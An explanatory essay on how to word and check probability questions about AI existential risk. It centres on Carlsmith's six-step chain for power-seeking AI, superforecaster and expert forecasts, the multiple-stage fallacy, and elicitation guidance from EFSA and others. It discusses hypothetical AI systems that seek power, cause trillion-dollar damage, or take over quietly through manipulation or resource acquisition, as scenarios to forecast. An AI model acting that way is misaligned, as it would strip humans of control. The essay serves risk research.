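| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 25% |
| High-impact failure | Deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% | 38% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
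| Catastrophe | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

The overall risk is the product of the six conditional probabilities:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. To find the risk given that APS systems are feasible, leave out the 65%, which gives 8%. Leaving out the 80% for incentives as well gives 10%, and leaving out the 40% for alignment difficulty gives 25%. Carlsmith could therefore have answered 5%, 8%, 10% or 25% without contradicting himself, depending on how much the question told him to assume.

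These figures also show how the estimate should change as it becomes clear whether the early steps hold. Someone who now thinks that APS systems are feasible and that companies have strong incentives to build them, but accepts the rest of Carlsmith's 2021 figures, should put the risk at 10%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. Expecting AI sooner can't explain the whole increase, because even certainty about feasibility and incentives would have raised the product of the steps to only 9.9%. He must also have raised at least one later step or given more weight to catastrophes outside the chain. The disempowerment step is a likely candidate. Nate Soares had argued, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, that AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone,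 and Carlsmith replied that he had been thinking of revising that step for this reason.

None of the figures is precise. Carlsmith reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and that his total was about 1% with low guesses for every step and about 40% with high ones.

### Giving a step its overall probability

A conditional question asks people to suppose things they may consider unlikely, and some will answer with the probability they would give anyway. The disempowerment step is an easy place to make this mistake. On Carlsmith's figures, the overall chance of disempowerment by 2070 is 5.4%, while the chance given the four earlier steps is 40%. Suppose that a respondent who shares all his beliefs reads "How likely is it that AI permanently disempowers humanity?" and writes down 5.4%. The product becomes

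0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.054 × 0.95 ≈ 0.007

or 0.7% instead of 5%. The respondent has counted the doubts about the first four steps twice, once in those steps and again in the 5.4%. Anyone who made the same mistake at every step would end up with about 0.003%. The researcher would see an extreme optimist, although the respondent agrees with Carlsmith about everything.

### What the superforecasters' answers imply together

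Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, $231,000 to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report and make their own forecasts. In September 2022, 21 of them answered separately. They then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in. Good Judgment took the median of everyone's last forecast in May 2023.

| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
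|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failure | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall, as stated | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought the first three steps (APS systems are feasible, in demand and hard to align) were more likely than Carlsmith did, and the rest much less likely. Their medians give the first three steps a combined chance of 42%, twice his 21%. If their overall 1% is right, the risk given those steps is about 2.4%, compared with his 25%. The two sides therefore differ fivefold on the overall risk and tenfold on the risk given the first three steps. Some of the difference comes from values, because whether permanent loss of power to AI would be an existential catastrophe depends largely on what one thinks makes the future valuable. Carlsmith gave this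 as a reason not to defer to the superforecasters' 40% on that question.

Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the overall risk. The superforecasters may each have been consistent, because each median can come from a different person. For example, three people might give the two steps in a chain probabilities of 10% and 10%, 50% and 10%, and 50% and 1%. Their totals would be 1%, 5% and 0.5%, with a median of 1%. But the median for the first step would be 50% and for the second 10%, and multiplying those gives 5%.

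In September 2022 the discrepancy was in the opposite direction, with a median overall estimate of 0.3% and a product of the median steps of about 0.9%. Checking whether people's steps match their totals requires comparing them person by person. Most of the original 21 gave a total close to the product of their own steps. One gave a total of 5% although their steps multiplied to less than 0.01%, and another gave 15% although theirs multiplied to about 0.4%. Both had given the same number for the disempowerment step as for their total, which suggests that they may have answered that step with an overall probability.

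Good Judgment also asked for the probability that humanity goes extinct or has its potential drastically curtailed by 2200 through loss of control of AGI, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. The median was 6%, and the median probability of AGI by 2070 was 40%. Together these imply

40% × 6% = 2.4%

for a catastrophe by 2200 from AGI that arrives by 2070.

The 2.4% and the 1% can both be right, because all six of Carlsmith's steps have to happen by 2070, while the AGI question ran until 2200. If the whole 1% falls in the 40% of cases where AGI exists by 2070, the risk given AGI is 2.5% by 2070. The remaining 3.5 percentage points of the 6% would then come between 2070 and 2200. The AGI question also covered any loss of control, including one that never caused a trillion dollars of damage. The 0.2% is harder to reconcile with the 2.4%, since more than 90% of the risk would have to come after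 2070 or by routes outside Carlsmith's chain.

The definitions of the AI also differ. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance that AGI would exist by then. An APS system needs to excel only at some tasks that bring power, and it can be feasible without anyone having built it. Carlsmith was unsure whether these differences justified so large a gap. A reader who treated the two terms as synonyms and multiplied the 6% by 80% instead of 40% would get 4.8%, double the correct figure.

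The conditional question does make it easier to see that the superforecasters and the Future Fund disagreed mainly about how dangerous AGI would be, rather than about whether it would come this century. Both gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2100. The Fund had put the same kind of catastrophe at 15% given AGI by 2070.

### A condition that quadruples the answer

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same people answered both conditional and unconditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who forecast alone and then in teams and had to explain their reasoning in writing. Because the accuracy of forecasts for 2100 could not be checked until then, the institute rewarded people for correctly predicting the other participants' forecasts.

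Rose Hadshar and the institute report a median superforecaster estimate of 0.38% for AI causing human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined to include any fall in the population below 5,000. The median AI expert gave 3%. Many teams thought it would be very hard, and largely pointless, for AI to kill the last few thousand people in remote places. There may have been less persuasion than the tournament's name implies, since one participant later said his group had barely argued.

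In a survey after the tournament, respondents estimated the risk assuming that AGI, or AI with a comparable effect on the economy, arrives by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or a transformation as profound as such AI would bring. It defined transformative AI as any case where the world economy grows by more than 15% in a year. The unconditional figures below come only from people who answered the survey, since not everyone did.

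| Extinction caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | About 9 |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | About 2 |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | About 2 |

The disagreement shrinks from ninefold to about twofold when the question assumes AGI and extends the time horizon by a century. Much of the apparent dispute over whether AI would kill everyone was about when powerful AI would arrive and how long the killing would take.

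The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 more than quadruples once they assume AGI by 2070, and this puts a limit on how likely they can think AGI is. The law of total probability says that a person's overall probability is an average of their probabilities with and without some event, weighted by how likely that event is. If *E* is extinction by 2100 and *A* is AGI by 2070, then

P(E) = P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | not A) × P(not A)

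The last term can't be negative, so P(E) is at least P(E | A) × P(A). Dividing by P(E | A) gives

P(A) ≤ P(E) / P(E | A) = 0.225% / 1% = 22.5%

Anyone whose risk estimate more than quadruples when a condition is assumed must give that condition a probability below 25%. If the condition is AGI by 2070, someone who thinks it is more than 25% likely has to raise the overall estimate or lower the conditional one.

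The superforecasters passed this test. In a companion article on timelines, Hadshar gives their medians from the same survey as 13% for AGI by 2070 and 3.8% for transformative AI. The 13% chance of AGI contributes 0.13 percentage points of the 0.225% risk. The other 0.095 points must come from the 87% of cases without AGI by 2070, which implies a risk of about 0.11% in those cases. Some of that risk could come from AGI arriving between 2070 and 2100.

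The superforecasters' risk estimates would also have been inconsistent under another of their own AGI forecasts. In the tournament, they gave a probability of about 21% that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050, and 75% by 2100. A straight line between those dates gives about 42% by 2070. Since 42% of 1% is 0.42%, the risk from AGI alone would be nearly twice the total risk. They also forecast when an AI system would pass a list of tests, including a two-hour Turing test, and their median date was 2060.

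The same group's forecast for "advanced AI by 2070" can therefore be reported as anything from 4% to more than 50%. Subgroups of only about 30 people answered some of these questions, but the different definitions probably explain more of the spread. Fully replacing human labor at low cost is a much higher bar than convincing one philosopher that AGI exists. If a conditional estimate doesn't define AGI, readers can easily multiply it by the wrong forecast.

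In 2022, the superforecasters expected a system to pass the list of tests 14 years later than AI experts did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, two years earlier than the median expert expected. If a superforecaster has raised their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070 to, say, 60%, and still puts the risk given AGI at 1%, their estimate of the overall risk must rise from 0.225% to at least 0.6%.

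### Different worlds behind the same condition

People who accept the same earlier steps can still picture different situations. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the questionnaire for reviewers of Carlsmith's report, called some of the claims it covered "imprecisely operationalized" and asked only for a loose sense of how likely they were. Loose wording does more harm in a chain of questions than in a single one, because each answer has to fit the ones before it.

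In a later argument about Carlsmith's incentives step, a critic described his 80% as the chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI, which made it look absurdly low. Another researcher, who gave the step 90%, pointed out that Carlsmith had asked about strong incentives to build APS systems, a much narrower idea. The first reader who objected to the 90% suggested that spending of more than $1 billion a year would count as a strong incentive, and considered the matter already settled. The researcher had meant something much larger, and was also allowing for the chance that another kind of AI would be more useful by the time people could build APS systems. The two agreed that buyers would pay over $50 billion for a strong APS system. Their probabilities differed mostly because they meant different things by "strong incentives".

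Paraphrasing a step can change it as well. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's alignment step as the claim that some capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones, and notes that its claims are not identical to his. Someone could give 95% to that claim and only 40% to Carlsmith's, which is that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. Replacing the 40% with 95% in his chain would raise the overall probability from 5% to 12%.

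The MTAIR project (Modelling Transformative AI Risks) turned the chain into interactive software, in which users set each probability with a slider. People at a workshop on the model found several problems with the individual steps, including that it was unclear whether the trillion dollars of damage should include money spent on defense. If AI systems stole and destroyed $600 billion worth of property, and governments spent another $700 billion securing their networks, the high-impact failure step would be true only if the defense spending counted.

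The trillion-dollar step also fits some routes to takeover poorly. In one scenario from the workshop, AI systems gain power through manipulation and economic pressure. In another, people hand power to systems that acquire resources legally. In both, humanity could lose control without a trillion dollars of visible damage occurring first. A respondent who expects a quiet takeover could therefore give this step a low probability and unintentionally produce a low estimate of the overall risk.

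A harder problem is whether the respondent should assume that aligned APS systems already exist when judging the later steps. Under Carlsmith's alignment step, safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones, but a careful company might still have built a safe one while a careless rival built a dangerous one. The workshop participants concluded that anyone judging the high-impact failure step has to average over several scenarios. In some, aligned systems help with defense. In others, early accidents have provoked a strong response without help from aligned systems, a dangerous system has appeared too suddenly for anyone to react, or every system is misaligned and the takeover is slow.

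A respondent who pictures only one of these worlds can give a very different answer. Suppose that, once the first four steps have come true, aligned APS systems have a 50% chance of existing. Suppose also that the chance of disempowerment is 20% if they exist and 60% if they don't. The right answer to the disempowerment question is then

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%

which is Carlsmith's figure. Someone who imagines only the world with aligned systems would answer 20%, and the chain would give 2.6%. Someone who imagines only the world without them would answer 60%, and the chain would give 7.7%.

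Choosing a world also means choosing a baseline, since aligned systems are more likely to exist if people have worked hard on safety. Carlsmith makes assumptions about safety effort in the other steps too. His estimate for alignment difficulty accounts for regulation and legal liability, which would make risky systems less attractive to deploy, and his estimate for high-impact failure accounts for the response to earlier, smaller accidents. In the disempowerment step, he considers it possible that the world "gets its act together" after a trillion dollars of damage. His 5% is therefore an all-things-considered estimate, although he doesn't mention a baseline in any step.

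A respondent with similar views who assumed no added effort might raise alignment difficulty from 40% to 50%, high-impact failure from 65% to 85%, and disempowerment from 40% to 60%, which would bring the total to 13%. Assuming no added effort at one step and the expected effort at the next would be worse, because the product wouldn't describe any world the respondent had in mind. Stating the baseline once at the top of the questionnaire may not prevent this, since the later steps describe disasters that would normally prompt more safety effort. A trillion-dollar failure is also evidence that earlier safety efforts fell short, so a respondent should take that into account unless the question fixes the level of effort separately.

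### Whether long chains give low answers

Critics of Carlsmith's method think that multiplying probabilities along a chain of steps tends to produce a low number whatever the facts are, a mistake usually called the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares argues that people try to look reasonably uncertain about each step. Someone who answers roughly 50% each time gets 12.5% from three steps and 1.6% from six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those figures, and Soares worried that it came mostly from this habit.

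Soares got different totals when he split the same question into different steps. With three broad steps, his quick estimates were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. With Carlsmith's six steps he got 69%, although his view of AI had not changed. Ben Garfinkel, one of the researchers who commented on the report, described a similar mismatch in a discussion under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. His steps implied 0.4%, but he said he would have predicted a couple of percent. Another commenter pointed out that anyone can lengthen a chain with trivial steps, such as the universe not having collapsed in the meantime. Ten such steps at 99% each would cut the total by about a tenth.

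The steps are related, and people find it hard to imagine learning that the earlier ones are true. If three surprising steps have already happened, whatever caused them may well cause the rest, so the later probabilities should often be close to 100%. Carlsmith lists this difficulty among the possible biases of his method. He also tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He warned that this was weak evidence, because he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six.

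Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, objected that its six steps lead a reader to picture a particular AI system and ask whether it would disempower humanity. Lifland would rather ask how likely the world is to reach a winning position, in which none of its many developers deploys such a system. When safety depends on every developer, a very high probability of failure may be correct, but people avoid such numbers because they sound overconfident. Carlsmith agreed that this condition mattered, but thought that a broad focus on winning would bring in questions outside his report, such as the misuse of aligned AI. Lifland's own answers to the six steps multiplied to 30%, so a long chain of steps doesn't force anyone to give a low number.

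Soares suggests also writing a chain for survival. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment proves fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and competently. Someone trying to sound uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Giving each step a moderate probability, which made catastrophe look unlikely before, now makes it look likely. Carlsmith restated his own steps as positive statements in an appendix, but that doesn't have this effect, because humanity then survives if any one of the statements is true.

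Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't really require all three conditions. Alignment might prove easy enough for a careless research community to manage, for example, or people might succeed with less than 20 years to prepare. Suppose that humanity is sure to survive if all three conditions hold and has a 40% chance otherwise. The chance of survival is then

22.5% + 77.5% × 40% = 53.5%

and the risk of catastrophe falls from 77.5% to 46.5%. The developers of the MTAIR model raise a related objection, that people got through earlier dangers by muddling along, without first meeting a list of requirements for safety. A survival chain leaves out those unplanned escapes and so makes catastrophe look too likely.

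An estimate built from a chain of steps to catastrophe also leaves out catastrophes that happen by other routes. Carlsmith acknowledges that this makes his 5% a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that skip one of his steps. He doesn't think such disasters make up most of the risk. Soares gives them more weight, and mentions that people could accidentally deploy a system that nobody found attractive to deploy.

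The MTAIR developers also found that the effect of uncertainty on an estimate depends on whether the chain of steps leads to catastrophe or to survival. Suppose each of two steps has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with both values equally likely. The product may be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. Its median is 9%, but its mean is 25%, the same as if both steps had been 50%. In their version of Carlsmith's model, adding this kind of uncertainty lowered the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% and left the mean almost unchanged. In a survival chain, it lowers the median chance of survival instead, which makes catastrophe look more likely. Someone who needs a single probability for a decision should use the mean, which avoids this apparent change in risk as long as the uncertainties about the steps are independent.

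Long chains also have defenders. Carlsmith thinks that some claims consist of many separate parts, such as the claim that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Someone who judged that story as a whole could easily overestimate its probability. An experienced forecaster similarly told Carlsmith's critics that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and that asking about each stage on the way to a war, for instance, usually brings the estimate down to a more sensible level. The longest chain he remembered using had four steps.

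Soares and Garfinkel both got lower probabilities when they used more steps. This supports the claim that multiplying steps biases estimates downward, but two people's quick estimates can't show how large the bias usually is. Good Judgment asked its superforecasters whether the product of their steps differed from the answer they would have given directly. Most of their totals matched the product, but this is little help in measuring the bias, because forecasters who have just filled in six probabilities can hardly avoid multiplying them. A fair test would need people who gave an overall estimate before they saw the steps.

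## Writing the question and testing how people read it

A question writer can catch many misreadings before collecting any answers. The writer should first name the decision the number will inform, then fill the four slots, write the question, test it on a few people, and revise it before asking the real respondents. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which relies on experts' estimates where data are missing, describes a similar order in its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014). A steering group drafts the question, may revise it several times, and settles the wording only after recruiting the experts.

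### Starting from the decision

Suppose that a minister will support a licensing law for very large AI models if it would take at least 1 percentage point off the risk of catastrophe by 2050. To inform that decision, the question writer needs two estimates for the same event and date, one with the law and one without. Respondents also need to type in a number, because answer options such as "0% to 5%" would hide a 1-point change. If nobody can say what the estimates will be used for, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* advises going back to the decision-makers to ask.

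Some numbers in a risk model don't need a carefully written question. EFSA suggests varying each input and formally consulting experts only about those that matter to the result. In Carlsmith's chain, raising the last step (whether the loss of power is an existential catastrophe) from 90% to 100% raises the total only from 4.9% to 5.4%. Raising the disempowerment step from 20% to 60% raises the total from 2.6% to 7.7%, so a modeller with one hour of an expert's time should use it on that step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly recommends skipping inputs that AI could hardly change, such as a probability that was already very high.

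It also helps to ask about quantities respondents are used to thinking about. In an invented example, EFSA needed to know how much a bacterium multiplies in imported food between the border and the consumer. The experts were used to thinking about contamination levels, so the steering group asked them what level a consignment would have when it reached the consumer if it crossed the border with 100 units per gram. Dividing the answer by 100 gave the growth factor. Similarly, few people have a feel for yearly hazard rates, but respondents can give the probability of an event by each of two dates, and a researcher can calculate the rate from those.

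### One vague question, three rewrites

"How likely is it that AI causes an existential catastrophe?" needs a different rewrite for each use. Someone deciding how much to worry about the next few decades could ask for an all-things-considered estimate:

> What is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe on or before December 31, 2050? An existential catastrophe here means that the actions of AI systems, whether or not a person ordered them, kill every human or permanently remove the world's governments and armed forces from human control. The catastrophe occurs on the day the last person dies or the day humans lose control, even if nobody notices at the time. Answer for the world as you expect it to go, including any laws, company safeguards and research. Allow for the chance that nobody builds AI capable of causing such a catastrophe.

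"On or before December 31, 2050" sets the horizon and, unlike "by 2050", clearly includes that year. The definition replaces "a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential", because two people could watch the same future and disagree about whether humanity had lost its potential. The new definition is narrower, since it excludes a permanent dictatorship run by people with AI's help. "Whether or not a person ordered them" includes deliberate misuse. The sentence about the date prevents some respondents from dating a takeover by the deaths that follow it. "The world as you expect it to go" sets the baseline, and the list after it reminds people to account for responses to the danger. Without the last sentence, some respondents would assume that powerful AI arrives.

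A legislator who wants to know where present policy leads could ask for a no-added-effort estimate:

> Suppose that after December 1, 2026, nobody does more to prevent an AI catastrophe than they were doing on that date, however dangerous AI turns out to be. Governments keep enforcing the AI laws they were enforcing then but add no new ones, and measures scheduled for later do not take effect. AI companies apply the same safeguards to new models and spend the same share of their budgets on safety. In every other way, AI develops as you would expect. The lack of extra effort is not evidence about how dangerous AI is. In this situation, what is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe on or before December 31, 2050?

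The second version should then repeat the first version's definition and date rule word for word, so that the two answers differ only because of the baseline. Each added phrase prevents a particular misreading.

| Phrase | What some respondents would otherwise do |
|---|---|
| "after December 1, 2026" | Take "today" to mean the day they answer |
| "however dangerous AI turns out to be" | Imagine fairly harmless AI, because they can't picture people ignoring a serious danger |
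| "measures scheduled for later do not take effect" | Count audits that companies have promised but not yet begun |
| "the same share of their budgets" | Assume a fixed number of dollars, which would be a much weaker effort if budgets grow |
| "In every other way, AI develops as you would expect" | Add a pause or a race that the writer didn't intend |
| "Do not treat the lack of extra effort as a clue" | Infer that people did little because AI proved safe |

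A risk modeller needs the probability for one node. This version adapts Carlsmith's disempowerment step:

> Assume that all four of these statements become true on or before December 31, 2050.
>
> 1. Companies can affordably build AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. We call these systems "power-capable".
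> 2. Buyers are willing to pay at least $50 billion a year for power-capable systems.
> 3. It is much harder to build power-capable systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways than ones that would seek it but still look attractive to use.
> 4. Some power-capable systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage, not counting money spent on defense.
>
> Assume nothing else. Safe systems of the same ability may or may not exist, and people respond to events as you would expect. What is the probability that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power to power-capable systems on or before December 31, 2050? Answer as if you had just learned that the four statements come true, and do not lower your answer because you find them unlikely.

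The numbered list makes the conditions harder to overlook. The $50 billion figure replaces "strong incentives", a phrase that two researchers discussing Carlsmith's chain understood differently, and the words about defense make clear whether security spending counts as damage. "Assume nothing else" and the sentence after it mean that respondents should average over worlds with and without safe systems, and allow for the response they expect. "As if you had just learned" means that they should treat the four statements as evidence about how dangerous AI is, which the no-added-effort version ruled out. The final instruction stops them from counting their doubts about the earlier steps twice. A modeller who uses this wording must also use it when asking how likely each statement is, because a probability given for "strong incentives" may not apply to a condition about $50 billion.

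### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts check a draft question by imagining a clairvoyant who knows everything that will happen. The question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the writer meant. Ronald Howard, who helped found the field, called this the clarity test in his 1988 article *Decision Analysis*. EFSA's scientists use a similar standard. In *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) call a question well defined if some study or procedure could settle it, at least in principle. They recommend checking each word and replacing vague ones such as "high", as well as words such as "safe" that imply a judgment about which risks are acceptable.

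A clairvoyant couldn't answer the original question without asking about the date and what counts as a catastrophe. The first rewrite is better, but if a terrorist killed everyone with a virus that an AI helped to design, the clairvoyant would still have to ask whether giving advice is one of "the actions of AI systems". The writer could fix this by adding "including advice without which the people involved would have failed".

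The no-added-effort version partly fails the clairvoyant test. The clairvoyant can see the event and its date, but only in the world that comes about, where governments may pass many new laws. If effort stays at its 2026 level, people can compare the estimate with what happened. If effort rises and no catastrophe follows, nobody will find out what would have happened without the added effort. If effort rises and a catastrophe happens anyway, it would probably have happened with less effort too, unless the added effort caused it.

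*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* concludes that subjective probabilities are not appropriate for a question that nobody can define well. This doesn't rule out every hypothetical, because Benford and colleagues let a question specify management actions, which governments may never take. The clairvoyant's difficulty also matters less when people agree on what would have happened in the hypothetical world. If the river peaks at 4.2 meters this winter, an engineer can say that the old 4-meter flood wall would have let the water in, even though the new wall kept it out. Nobody has an equally trusted model of what AI would do in a world that ignored it, so respondents have to supply their own.

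The writer can describe the hypothetical world in more detail but can't make it observable, so it may help to add smaller questions whose answers can be checked. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends asking about quantities that experts could observe directly. For AI, a researcher could ask how often testers will get a model to give dangerous advice with its safeguards on and with them off, and then run both tests. The results would show whether a respondent's beliefs about safeguards are accurate, though they wouldn't settle the risk of catastrophe.

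### Finding out what respondents thought the question meant

A question that would satisfy a clairvoyant can still confuse people who read it quickly. EFSA recommends a pilot with about three to five people who understand the topic but did not help to write the survey. A pilot of that size catches common misreadings and misses many rare ones. If 30% of readers misread a phrase, the chance that at least one of five pilot participants does so is

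1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

but if only 10% misread it, the chance is 41%. It takes 22 participants to have a 90% chance of meeting a misreading that affects one reader in ten.

In a think-aloud interview, participants say what they are thinking as they work out an answer, and the interviewer listens for assumptions. For example, a participant who says "they'll have banned it by then" while answering the version that assumes no added effort is no longer applying that baseline. Interviewers can also ask participants to restate the question in their own words. Asking "What did the question tell you to assume about new laws?" is more useful than asking "Was the question clear?", because people who misread a question usually think it was clear.

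Both kinds of interview take too long for a large survey, but researchers can add two short follow-up questions. They can ask which level of safety effort respondents had in mind, with options such as "about today's", "what I expect to happen" and "I didn't think about it". They can also ask for the latest date on which a catastrophe would have counted. These questions should come after the estimate, because asking them first would draw attention to the baseline and the date and might change the answer. Even then, some people will choose whichever assumption makes their number look reasonable.

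Randomly assigning respondents to different wordings tests how they read a question without relying on what they say about their own thinking. Wordings meant to be equivalent should produce similar answers, while "within 10 years" and "within 100 years" should produce different ones unless respondents expect all the danger in the first 10 years. Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010) report in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* that slight rephrasing has shifted numerical answers by 4% to 15%.

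Another test is to ask for the same judgment in two forms. Knol and colleagues describe a study of genetically modified crops in which experts scored how strongly each source of uncertainty affected a risk assessment. The experts then divided poker chips among the same sources to show how much they would pay to remove each one. The two rankings did not agree well. Some experts may have misunderstood a task, or they may have had reasons for spending money that were unrelated to their scores. The researchers could not go back and ask them why, so a survey that uses this test should leave time for follow-up.

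Respondents' comments can also show where they read a question differently. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, experts said that different readings of the questions might have affected the results. They also disagreed about what counted as a policy action, a problem that could easily arise with "safety effort" in an AI survey. They wanted an "I don't know" box, because choosing "very low confidence" did not mean the same thing. In a related study of phthalates (chemicals that soften plastic), *Policy relevant results from an expert elicitation on the health risks*, experts complained that they could not explain their answers to one questionnaire. An AI survey can avoid the last two problems by adding an option to skip and a comment box.

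### Agreeing on the conditions before giving numbers

Formal elicitation methods set the background conditions before asking for estimates. EFSA recommends telling every expert the purpose of the exercise, the assumptions and the reasons for them, and how the results will be used. Experts who answer separately should receive the same written briefing. Knol and colleagues describe an air pollution study in which the organizers told experts to assume that very fine particles cause heart problems, then asked how likely various biological mechanisms were, so that even an expert who doubted the link could answer.

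The experts in that study met as a group and could discuss and slightly alter the wording, which helped people from different disciplines understand the questions in the same way. Knol and colleagues advise against such changes when experts are interviewed separately, because later experts might then answer a different question from earlier ones.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) combines private estimates with discussion. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for people who run trials of treatments for rare diseases, describes the steps of a workshop. The organizers explain the background, define the statistical terms and work through an example. Each expert then answers alone, the group discusses an anonymous chart of the estimates, and each expert answers again. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol to identify emerging issues,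 sought agreement on what the terms meant but not on the scores.

This is a good rule for AI risk, where people need to share a baseline and a date but have real disagreements about the danger. If one expert says 60% and another 2%, the discussion may reveal that the first was assuming no new laws. But a change between rounds could then reflect either a corrected reading of the question or a persuasive argument. A short discussion of the wording before the first estimates, with no numbers mentioned, would separate these two effects.

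AI researchers have begun to use these methods. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adopts IDEA, and for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates in two rounds, with a guided discussion in between. In the second study, language models also gave estimates in the role of the experts. Their probabilities were close to the human ones, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attacks were lower. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted to know whether language models could replace scarce experts. One tool for this, AutoElicit, has been shown to work only on structured tasks such as medical classification, and the nodes of an AI risk model may be much more ambiguous. A writer could reasonably ask a language model to list possible readings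 of a draft, but would still need to test the draft on people to learn how they read it.

The advice to test questions is easier to defend than the finer details of these protocols. M. Granger Morgan, who co-wrote a standard textbook on uncertainty in policy analysis, lists repeated testing and refinement of the questions as a key issue in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*. But *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found little empirical evidence for the recommendations on almost every choice of method. EFSA also acknowledges that its advice rests largely on the judgment of experienced practitioners.

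### How much detail to include

More detail leaves respondents with fewer gaps to fill, but it can also skew their answers. EFSA warns that a specific number in a question can act as an anchor, pulling estimates toward it. The $1 trillion figure in the node version could make a respondent think of an economic crisis and underestimate the chance of a quiet takeover.

Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely. If a scenario has six features, each with a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has only about a 12% chance. The answer then applies to a small share of possible futures, and respondents may struggle to take such a specific scenario seriously. Long scenarios also tire respondents, who may stop rereading the baseline by the fifth page.

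A pilot can help the writer decide which details to keep. If participants make the same assumption with and without a phrase, the writer can remove the phrase. If only half of them assume that promised audits will happen, the writer has reason to keep the sentence about scheduled measures.

A grid that asks for several dates under several baselines has similar advantages and drawbacks. With three dates and three baselines, each respondent gives nine answers, and a researcher can check whether the stated risk falls as the horizon gets longer. But the layout encourages shortcuts. Someone might enter 4%, 10% and 20% for 2030, 2040 and 2050 assuming no added effort, then halve each number for the expected effort and halve it again for a strict law. These answers could be sincere, but it would be odd if a law passed in 2028 cut the risk by the same proportion over its first two years as over its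 first 22. Asking for a reason in one or two cells, or giving each person only four of the nine cells, would make it harder to fill in the grid by arithmetic.

### Checking that the answers fit together

Some combinations of answers can't all be right, whatever the facts about AI. The checks below assume the answers use the same definitions and, except in the first row, the same date.

| Check | Answers that fail |
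|---|---|
| A later date cannot lower the probability | 8% by 2040, but 6% by 2050 |
| A broader event cannot be less likely than a narrower one | 5% for extinction, but 3% for extinction or permanent loss of control |
| The overall risk must be at least the risk given AGI times the chance of AGI | 60% for AGI and 10% for catastrophe given AGI, but 3% overall |
| The overall risk must be at most that product plus the chance of no AGI | 90% for AGI and 10% for catastrophe given AGI, but 25% overall |

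The last two rows follow from the law of total probability, because the risk without AGI must lie between 0% and 100%.

Mara gives a 60% chance of AGI and a 10% chance of catastrophe given AGI, so her overall risk must be between 6% and 46%. Her answer is 6%, the bottom of that range, because she thinks only AGI could cause the catastrophe. In the last row, the product is 9% and the chance of no AGI is 10%, so the overall risk can't exceed 19%.

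When a question involves a chain of steps, the researcher should ask for a person's overall estimate first, then for an estimate of each step. The overall estimate should not be lower than the product of the estimates for the steps.

If a respondent's all-things-considered estimate is higher than their no-added-effort estimate, it is worth asking why, though the answers may not be a mistake. The respondent might expect governments to repeal existing rules, or think that extra safety work will backfire by making AI easier to sell.

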